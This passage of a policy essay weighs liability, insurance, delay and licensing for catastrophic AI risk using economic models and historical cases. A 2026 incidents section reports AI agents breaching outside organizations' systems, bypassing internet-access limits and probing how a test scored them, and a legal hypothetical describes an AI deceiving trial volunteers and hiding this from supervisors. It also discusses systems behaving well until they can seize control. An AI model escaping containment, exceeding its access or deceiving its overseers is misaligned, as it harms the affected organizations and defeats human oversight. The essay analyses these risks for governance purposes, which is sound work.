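Some releases will turn out to be mistakes whoever bears the burden of proof, and Thierer's default relies on people correcting them afterwards. This may well produce safer toys or toasters than an official who tried to foresee every danger would. Whether it would work for AI depends on what makes such correction possible.

### Learning from small mistakes

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the fullest case for this approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, which means keeping enough money, skill and spare capacity to cope with dangers once they appear. A government that bans a suspect medicine is practicing anticipation. Drug companies that can develop new medicines quickly add to a country's resilience, because they help it cope with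 a disease that nobody predicted.

Wildavsky thought resilience usually works better, mainly because people are bad at predicting. A town that spends its whole emergency budget on flood walls has nothing left when a fire breaks out. Small failures teach people things they could not learn by planning. He objected to "trial without error", the demand that people solve a technology's problems before they introduce it, because it rules out the trials that would teach them how. Restricting a familiar danger may also expose people to an unfamiliar one, as when farmers replace a banned pesticide with one they don't know how to handle.

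He also held that richer people are safer because they can afford better food, housing and doctors. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic summary from a free-market think tank, he concluded that any safety regulation should at least save more people than it kills. A very expensive rule could fail this test by making people poorer.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within days Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his theory, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to a scientific magazine. He thought it showed that accidents are a part of life. The accident fits his theory well. It wrecked the reactor, but little radiation escaped. Investigators traced it to a stuck valve and to operators who misread their instruments, and the industry then improved its training.

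People could learn from Three Mile Island because the accident was small enough to survive, they could find its cause, and the survivors were able to change their practices before the next accident. Aviation usually meets these conditions too. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years. He attributes such progress to harm that customers suffer immediately and can easily see. Progress is much slower when the harm appears late, as with cigarettes, or falls on other people, as with polluted rivers. It is also slower when there is no time between trials. A carmaker that sends faulty software to a million cars overnight can't learn from the first hundred crashes in time to prevent the rest.

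In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky accepted that resilience is not always enough and that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had described a situation in which "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe", and wrote that people in it need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But Wildavsky was wary of anyone who used a tiny chance of irreversible disaster to override every other consideration, since almost any trial has such a chance.

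*Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) compares resilience with conventional risk analysis for such threats and finds the two about equally suitable. This weakens the argument that AI calls for resilience because nobody can predict what it will do. Unpredictability makes a danger harder to prevent without making it any easier to survive.

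Nuclear physicists have faced the risk of both correctable and uncorrectable errors. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium that they had thought inert took part in the reaction. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation, but the designers found their mistake and could correct later bombs. Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that such a bomb could not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, which would have ended almost all life. Nobody could have corrected an error in that calculation after a test, and Nielsen is glad that the physicists were wrong about lithium instead.

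An AI system that people can switch off resembles the lithium case, and one that could take permanent control resembles the nitrogen case. People may not know in advance which kind of system they are testing. Having less time to decide makes this worse. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that safety from technology could lie only in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes him with some sympathy and would leave the problem to later generations if superintelligence were not in prospect. He expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of new dangers, which would leave less time for each decision.

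### When lawsuits work better than rules

Learning also requires a reason to change. Liability provides one by making people pay for the harm they cause, and regulation by telling them beforehand what to do. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine which works better.

Liability works better than regulation when the people who create a risk know more about it than officials do. A baker knows her own delivery routes, so it makes sense to let her choose her precautions and pay for her accidents. Liability is also usually cheaper to run, because courts get involved only when somebody gets hurt, while inspectors have to visit careful bakers too. Regulation works better when the people responsible could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Victims may not sue if the harm appears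 decades later, is spread thinly over many people, or can't be traced.

| Factor | A bakery's delivery van | A factory leaking a slow poison | An AI system that could replace humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The bakery | Often officials, if they pay for research | The developer, though nobody knows enough |
| Could the responsible party pay? | Yes, with insurance | Perhaps not | No |
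| Would it face a lawsuit? | Almost always | Often not | Not if replacement happens |
| Which costs less to run? | Liability | It depends on how many factories there are | Probably regulation, since few companies build frontier models |

Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment usually need regulation. For technology that could replace humanity, liability's only advantage is that developers know more about the risks than regulators do, and a regulator could reduce that advantage by requiring developers to share what they know. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator may set a standard too low for lack of information, and the threat of a lawsuit then gives companies a reason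 to do more than the minimum. For AI, this supports keeping liability for the many harms that companies can pay for.

### A company that cannot pay

Someone who cannot pay for the harm he causes is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that the threat of a lawsuit affects such a person only up to the value of what he owns. If he has $30,000, he will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000. In general, if an accident has probability p and causes harm L, and the responsible party owns assets worth y, then

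expected harm = pL, but expected penalty = p × (the smaller of y and L)

Suppose a chemical company worth $50 million could cause an accident that does $1 billion of damage. A new valve costs $1 million and would cut the chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The valve is a bargain for society because it prevents $10 million of expected harm (1 percent of $1 billion). But it reduces the company's expected penalty by only $500,000 (1 percent of $50 million), so a company that cares only about money won't buy it.

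Companies that couldn't pay for all the damage they might cause have too little reason to take care. Shavell found that this problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes companies liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, than under strict liability, which makes them liable regardless. Under a negligence rule, reasonable care frees a company from the whole penalty instead of only making the penalty less likely, so even these companies may think a precaution worth taking. But the rule helps only if a court can say what reasonable care is. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe, and current American law doesn't count declining to build the system as a precaution that a developer should have taken.

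American agencies value a life at $10 million, so the extinction of everyone alive would be a loss of about $80 quadrillion. According to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in September. A company worth that much could pay about $1 of every $57,000 it owed. If its system had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, the expected harm would be $800 trillion, and the company's expected liability would be at most $14 billion. A $20 billion safety measure that removed the whole risk would prevent expected harm worth 40,000 times its cost. The threat of a lawsuit still would not make the measure worth buying, because it would cost more than the company's expected liability.

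Even $14 billion is too high. A company's valuation mostly reflects what investors hope it will earn, and that hope would disappear in a catastrophe. Collecting the money would also require somebody to sue and win. After extinction there would be no plaintiff, judge or defendant. After a permanent loss of control there might be plaintiffs, but no court could enforce its judgment against the system in charge. Courts would keep working for a long time during a gradual handover, but a plaintiff would have trouble finding a defendant, since thousands of institutions would each have handed over a little control, often with their customers' agreement.

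A developer's owners and staff would also die if its technology killed everyone, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than any lawsuit could. This probably explains some of the caution that companies show. But people often accept a 1 percent chance of death for money, fame or a cause, and climbers have accepted worse odds on some Himalayan peaks. The staff would also weigh mainly their own lives and their families', though the risk would fall on 8 billion people.

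Ordinary insurance does not solve the problem either. Shavell pointed out that if the man with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne, so he may sensibly buy less. A government can make insurance compulsory, as the United States does for nuclear power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the American system, in which private insurers cover about the first $500 million of a reactor accident, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility for the rest. The paper recommends a similar system for AI catastrophes. The private layers would cover a serious accident, but they add up to about one six-millionth of the loss from extinction.

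*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they create. Developers would pay the premium before any disaster, so the scheme does not depend on suing them afterward, when they might be dead. But the fair premium for a 1 percent chance of extinction would be $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output. A company worth $1.4 trillion would have to spend everything it had to cover a chance of about 1 in 57,000. For any higher risk, charging the full premium would amount to forbidding the release.

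### Punishing near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. Developers would then have to pay before a catastrophe that could leave no one to collect damages.

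He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a dangerous new drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each of the 100 plaintiffs receives another $20 million.

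A company deciding whether to deploy the system would still expect to pay less than $2 billion, because the failure might never happen or never come to light. If the failure had an even chance of reaching a court, the award would have to be $4 billion for the company to face the full expected cost in advance.

This would be a much stronger deterrent than a lawsuit after a catastrophe. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and a 30 percent chance of first causing a lesser harm that leads to a ruinous award. A company worth $1.4 trillion would expect to lose 30 percent of its value, or $420 billion, which is 30 times the $14 billion in the earlier example. That expected loss would still be far less than $800 trillion, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

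American courts couldn't easily adopt the proposal. They generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based an award on a disaster that didn't happen. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times compensation will be constitutional. Weil acknowledges most of this and would prefer that legislatures change the law. He also wants strict liability. Keith Porcaro makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, though he concedes that it "doesn't soothe angst about existential risk".

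Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Weil replies that every policy on AI needs such an estimate, if only implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen the system fail. This is a fair reply to people who want regulators to set the rules, but it doesn't help a developer trying to work out in advance how much caution the law requires. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* doubts that awards like these would send a clear enough signal to make developers more careful.

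The most serious difficulty is that there may be no near misses. A sufficiently capable system might behave well until it could take control, and its first visible failure would then come too late to correct. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if developers expect few warnings. In the discussion of his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that companies might eliminate the warnings without eliminating the danger. For example, a developer might avoid a lawsuit by training its system never to deceive volunteers in a drug trial, but the system might still deceive people about something larger. Weil would therefore limit punitive damages to harms whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but a jury might find it hard to tell which harms those are.

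In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects. Society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the dangers of their systems, and a company may be less eager to look for them if plaintiffs can later use what it finds. He wants government or independent experts to investigate and reduce the risks in advance.

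To address several of these problems, Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance that increases with a system's capabilities. A developer that couldn't get coverage from an insurer, or raise enough money from investors to cover itself, couldn't deploy the system. He calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation. In practice it is a form of prior approval, with an insurer in place of a public official. Weil therefore starts out relying on after-the-fact remedies for catastrophic risks but ends up requiring developers to get approval before deployment.

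### The value of keeping a choice open

If a mistake can't be repaired, it may be worth waiting to learn more before risking it. The American economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of land that people could develop now or later but could never restore.

Suppose a town can dam a valley and earn $10 million from it in each of the next two decades. The valley contains a plant that scientists are studying. There is a 40 percent chance that the plant will be worth $40 million in the second decade, but only if the valley is still dry. Building the dam now earns the town $20 million, while never building it earns an expected $16 million (40 percent of $40 million), so building seems better.

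But the town could wait for the scientists' results. If the plant is valuable, the town keeps the valley and gains $40 million. If not, it builds the dam and earns $10 million in the second decade. The expected gain from waiting is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10, or $22 million. This is $6 million more than the town would gain by never building, and the difference comes entirely from being able to act on what it learns. Economists call this difference quasi-option value. Building today is better than never building, but the town would be wrong to do it because waiting is better still.

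The same reasoning affects the break-even probability for AI. With a benefit of $1 quadrillion, a loss of $80 quadrillion and a 1 percent chance of extinction, going ahead has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 80, or $0.19 quadrillion, so it passes the test. But if a few years' delay cost a tenth of the benefit, and research in the meantime showed for certain whether the system was dangerous, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.99, or about $0.89 quadrillion, more than four times as much. Waiting would still be better if the research caught only about one dangerous system in eight, provided it raised no false alarms.

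This argument requires that people learn something while they wait. If the research found nothing, the delay would only reduce the benefit by a tenth. Many developers say that they learn how to make AI safe by building it and watching how people use it, and Wildavsky would probably have agreed. That is a good reason to build and study systems that people can still control, but not to take the one step that could prevent anyone from using what they learned. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since patients can die waiting for a cure. Arrow and Fisher's argument is strongest when waiting leaves more options open than going ahead, as it does when the danger is extinction.

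### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers had several chances to learn from mistakes they survived. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

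On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, another safety organization, published outside investigations of the Hugging Face incident on August 26. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test scored them. On August 28 OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run, which it had also paused, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

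Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in early September. On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, 23 days after OpenAI's restart. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. By the end of the month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

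A defender of permissionless innovation can cite all this as evidence for trial and error. The companies and the organizations they harmed survived. OpenAI traced the July incident to its agents within days, outsiders examined the incident, and competing companies stopped valuable work of their own. OpenAI's September incident also seems to have been much smaller. Remedies from outside the companies have begun too. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. It also quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who argues that people can still sue when it is unclear how an AI system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she says, a court can infer fault without examining its software.

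A critic can point out that the same kind of error recurred. In July and again in September, an AI system got out of an environment that was supposed to contain it. By the second time, its developer had already investigated, paused and restarted. Anthropic's faulty tests had begun about three months before it disclosed them, so its first mistakes did not prevent the later ones. The legal remedies are also slow. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, published by the arbitration provider JAMS, describes the extent of the harm and the parties' responsibilities as still under investigation. Meanwhile, the companies decided for themselves when to stop and resume.

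People may pause, restart and fail again before they understand a problem, so a repeated failure doesn't by itself show that they failed to learn. In January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, made dozens of changes without knowing the cause, and resumed flights in March. Another Comet broke up in April. Engineers tested a whole cabin to destruction in a water tank only after that crash, and found that repeated changes in pressure had cracked the metal. Aircraft became much safer as a result.

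The Comet airliner's engineers could learn from a second failure, and they had as long as they needed to study the wreckage. AI developers have been similarly fortunate so far, because none of the systems that escaped could keep people from shutting it down. These incidents are good evidence that companies can detect and respond to errors of this size, but they are also evidence that a company can wrongly believe it has fixed a containment problem. That mistake was tolerable in September 2026, but it would not be with a system that people could no longer switch off.

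## What waiting costs and who gains the power to permit

A company that holds back an AI system until it can reliably contain the system also holds back whatever good the system would do. Advocates of permissionless innovation argue that people underrate the harm of delay because they rarely see its victims. If a drug poisons someone, his family can find out what happened and sue, but if he dies because nobody has yet sold the drug that would have saved him, they probably never learn that he could have lived. Advocates also ask who would have the power to make everyone wait, and what else that person might do with it.

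### Measured costs of precaution

Until 1962, a company in the United States could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration objected to its safety evidence within a set time. After that, the company had to wait for the agency's approval and also show that the drug worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), economist Sam Peltzman used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict that companies would have introduced about 40 drugs a year under the old rules. The actual number averaged about 16. He also used sales figures to estimate what new drugs were worth to patients. After allowing for the money people saved by not buying useless drugs, he put the net loss at $250 million to $350 million a year, roughly 6 percent of spending on prescription drugs.

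The main criticism is that Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline. The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain during the 1960s. The law therefore probably caused a large part of the American decline, but not all of it. Peltzman also judged a drug's value by what people paid for it, although Congress had acted partly because patients and doctors could not tell which drugs worked.

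After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan stopped all its reactors within about 14 months and burned more imported fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions, and by much less in regions that had relied less on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these differences to estimate how many more people died in very cold weather because they cut back on heating. They found at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population, or about 4,600 nationwide if the rest of the country responded in the same way. They concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

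The effect of prices is hard to separate from everything else that changed after the accident. The government was also urging people to save electricity, and He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, blamed that campaign for many deaths, especially in hot weather when people used less air conditioning. The price study also leaves out any second accident that the shutdown may have prevented. And Japan could have kept the reactors off while paying for old people's heating, so some of the deaths may be due to how it carried out the shutdown.

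Relying on lawsuits can also discourage invention. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. Advocates of permissionless innovation therefore have to accept some lost inventions.

These studies are good evidence that precaution can kill people, and that officials who count only the accidents they prevent will be too cautious. But they don't show how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking to prevent such deaths.

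### How much risk a planner would accept

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Jones imagines a planner who chooses, on everyone's behalf, how long to use a powerful AI system. Each year of use makes people richer but also carries a chance of killing everyone.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 worth of goods and services a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years' consumption. Suppose that another year of AI would raise consumption by 10 percent and carry a 1 percent chance of extinction. The expected loss is 1 percent of six, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so the planner continues. If the chance of extinction were 2 percent, the loss would be 12 percent and the planner would never start. In general, the planner continues as long as

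value of a year of life (in years of consumption) < growth rate ÷ annual extinction risk

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, so the planner eventually stops. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists measure with risk aversion, or γ. If γ is 1, doubling people's consumption makes them better off by the same amount however rich they are. With a 1 percent annual risk, the planner then uses the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

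In a second model, Jones treated extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they first use the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. If AI halves the death rate, they live for 200. The table shows the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept for different benefits.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
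|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, making everyone infinitely rich hardly raises the acceptable risk, because the model caps the well-being that money can provide and people in rich countries are already fairly close to that cap. Longer life raises the acceptable risk a great deal, because the model puts no such cap on the value of extra years and because extinction also takes away years of life. So the economic case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medical advances. Someone who expects AI to bring faster growth but few cures should accept a risk of only a few percent, unless they think γ is close to 1.

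Jones calls his annual risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up" and does not claim to settle whether to stop AI. Like the break-even formula, his model treats a risk of extinction as no worse than the same number of expected deaths, though he acknowledges that people who consider extinction worse might accept less risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a similar formula, warns that this approach bases the amount of existential risk humanity should accept on one representative person's attitude to risk.

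The model's results are stranger if the planner cares nearly as much about the distant future as about the present. With γ at 2, unlimited consumption and no medical gains, the acceptable risk of extinction falls from 7 percent to 3 percent, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. This version holds births per person constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever, and the planner accepts the risk for the sake of that larger population. Jones shows that even when the number of births is fixed, a planner who counts all future lives equally would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction to double life expectancy. People who find that absurd have a reason to distrust the formula when it favors large gambles in less extreme cases.

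The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended it to include pauses. Corrected code from August 2025 shows that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

### Why a better technology can deserve a slower start

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagined an economy in which each industry can keep its old technology or switch to one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will prove disastrous, and if it does, some industries that have switched won't be able to switch back. For example, schools that come to depend on chatbots may be unable to remove them, even if teachers find that students are learning less.

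In this model, people become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disastrous technology has about a 10 percent chance of revealing itself in any given year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is disastrous has fallen to about 8 percent, and after twenty to about 3 percent. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do least damage, and to add the others as confidence grows.

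Acemoglu and Lensman also found that when a disaster would do great damage, a technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly. Its greater capability would make the damage larger, while a short delay would lose a smaller share of its total benefit. Suppose people discount future output by 5 percent a year. If the technology's output grows by 2 percent a year, all its future output is worth about 33 times the first year's, so a year's delay loses at most about 3 percent of it. If output grows by 4 percent a year, the total is worth 100 times the first year's, and the delay loses at most about 1 percent. This is a good reply to the argument that AI is too promising to delay.

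In this model, firms that would pay for only part of the damage from a disaster adopt the technology too quickly. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use can be profitable even if it is very harmful to society. A regulator could correct this with a different tax for each industry, or do some good by forbidding the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen far enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis is hard to apply to replacement for two reasons. It counts damage as lost output, which they note may not be appropriate for existential risk. Years without harm are also weaker evidence of safety for an AI system that might behave well until it could take control. A gradual rollout would still limit how much depends on AI while people study it.

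Gans argues against waiting when people can learn about a harm only by using the technology. A laboratory test can't show how many jobs a chatbot will eliminate, so slowing its release would also slow the learning. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains that this argument depends on whether people can withdraw the technology or fix the problems later, as a company can with a customer-service chatbot.

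### Bostrom's case for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if we wait to build superintelligence, people could die before it can save them. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse aging. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

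His simplest calculation counts only the people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live for another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases their life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence is assumed to add. If it added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent.

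The calculation also assumes that the only alternative is never to build superintelligence. If people can instead wait for safer methods, the average person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during each year of delay. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining extinction risk every year. If the risk is 50 percent, a year's research removes five percentage points, which is worth the wait. Once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, another year removes less than two points, and the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch. The wait is about nine years if the risk starts at 50 percent and about eight months if it starts at 20 percent. If it starts at 5 percent, the best choice is to launch immediately.

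Bostrom then made his model more realistic. In this version, people who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with their lives, should usually wait longer, while the prospect of a much better life after superintelligence is a reason to hurry. He also assumes that safety research will go fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study, and in many of these cases he recommends pausing then for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". So even someone who gives this much weight to the harm of delay would often hold back a finished system, whereas Thierer's default would let the company release it.

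The most obvious objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone not yet born. He defers an analysis that includes them to later work. If they count, extinction is a far greater loss, while a delay of a few years takes little from them.

Another objection applies even if we consider only people alive today. Bostrom notes that we could read the chance of extinction as the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple calculation would then also favor a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people if the remaining 3 percent lived for 1,400 years each, because that averages 42 years per person. Most of us would call that mass murder. A shared gamble is fairer because everyone has the same chance, but the example shows that life expectancy isn't the only thing that matters. Bostrom's later models include risk aversion, but they don't account for whether the people exposed to the risk have agreed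 to it.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström counted Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic expected people to quote it as a general endorsement of speed, despite its caveats. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

### Does a good gamble give a company permission?

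None of these models justifies a company taking the gamble for everyone. Jones's planner counts everyone's welfare equally, and a company's directors have no duty to do so. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* points out that society's ability to decide collectively about AI is "a big if". Acemoglu and Lensman expect private firms to move too fast unless somebody corrects their incentives. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who want to survive should be willing to accept an even higher one.

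Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. Jones likewise expects poor people to accept more risk in exchange for higher living standards, because extra money is worth more to them. So a launch date that suits a dying billionaire could be too risky for a healthy student, and both would die if the launch went wrong.

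Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery raises a problem of consent. A patient with heart disease may reasonably choose a dangerous operation, and a surgeon may advise it. But the surgeon may not operate on a patient who has refused, however good the odds, and certainly not on the healthy people in the waiting room. A developer could reply that it can't ask eight billion people, and that inaction also puts them at risk. That is a reason to find a fair way to decide for everyone, but it doesn't follow that whoever builds the system first should decide.

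### The power to refuse

Any such method gives somebody power, and Thierer and his allies doubt that anyone would use it well. Their most familiar worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators. In testimony to a House committee in 2025, Thierer quoted the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", because only people with resources will get through it. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) applies this to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have backed a slowdown. If everyone must slow down and pay for audits, the leading companies will find it easier to stay ahead.

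Thierer has also objected to the government's informal national-security review, which can delay a model without much public explanation. In a July column, partly reprinted in Instapundit's *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, James Pethokoukis cites this complaint and adds that such a delay is "dicey" for a wealthy company and "impossible" for a start-up that publishes its models. Thierer's August discussion, presented by the R Street Institute, also covered whether existing laws and liability could address AI's harms without giving the government broad authority over releases.

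Capture is a serious danger in fields where many small firms could otherwise compete, such as hairdressing or taxi services. It matters less for the most expensive AI models, since few newcomers could afford to build one. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter article wary of national AI rules, describes a House bill that reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending. The article still warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could block companies as effectively as a ban, which is a good reason to license enough assessors. But an exemption based on size would also exempt a small company with a dangerous system.

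Officials may also use a permit to punish people. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) criticizes a Senate bill that would make developers give details of their most advanced models to the Energy Department, which could nationalize the technology if it judged certain disasters likely enough. The magazine argues that fewer people would want to build the best system if the government could take it from them. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* reports that Anthropic refused to accept a Pentagon contract without a promise that the military would not use its technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain threat, which would have forced many large firms to stop doing business with it. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic and called the Pentagon's actions "classic illegal First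 Amendment retaliation".

This is good evidence that officials abuse their power over AI companies, but they did not need a licensing law to do it. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite this episode as a reason to create an expert agency with proper rules. Without a formal permit system, companies may still need permission, and may have to bargain for it in private with whichever official can hurt them.

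The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is open to some rules. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the executive branch to abuse any power to shut models down, and wants a clear threshold for catastrophe and a role for judges. Earlier that year, he warned that rigid rules could "smother" the technology before people fully understood its benefits. His safeguards would reduce the risk of abuse without removing the power to stop a catastrophic system. Rules could also require an agency to publish its reasons and decide by a deadline.

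Naam objects to central control itself. He recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that the printing press could spread serious evils, and that the Pope concluded the authorities had to control it. Naam thinks the Pope was right to fear for the Church, but not for the world, since Martin Luther later used the press to break the Church's monopoly. Naam wants several companies to compete, and he wants open models that anyone can use to serve as a further check. He also wants people to use different AI systems to check one another, and defenders to have tools as good as the attackers'. He concedes that attacks on software will probably get worse before defenses catch up.

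Competition would make it harder for one company or government to rule everyone through AI. But it would not prevent a gradual handover to AI, and it might speed one up, since a bank that insists on human judgment may lose customers to a bank that doesn't. The absence of a public regulator leaves the decision to a few executives. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that public institutions with defined procedures should have it instead. The article reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure, about 80 percent of which it describes as non-cancellable. These commitments add to the conflict of interest that worries Yampolskiy.

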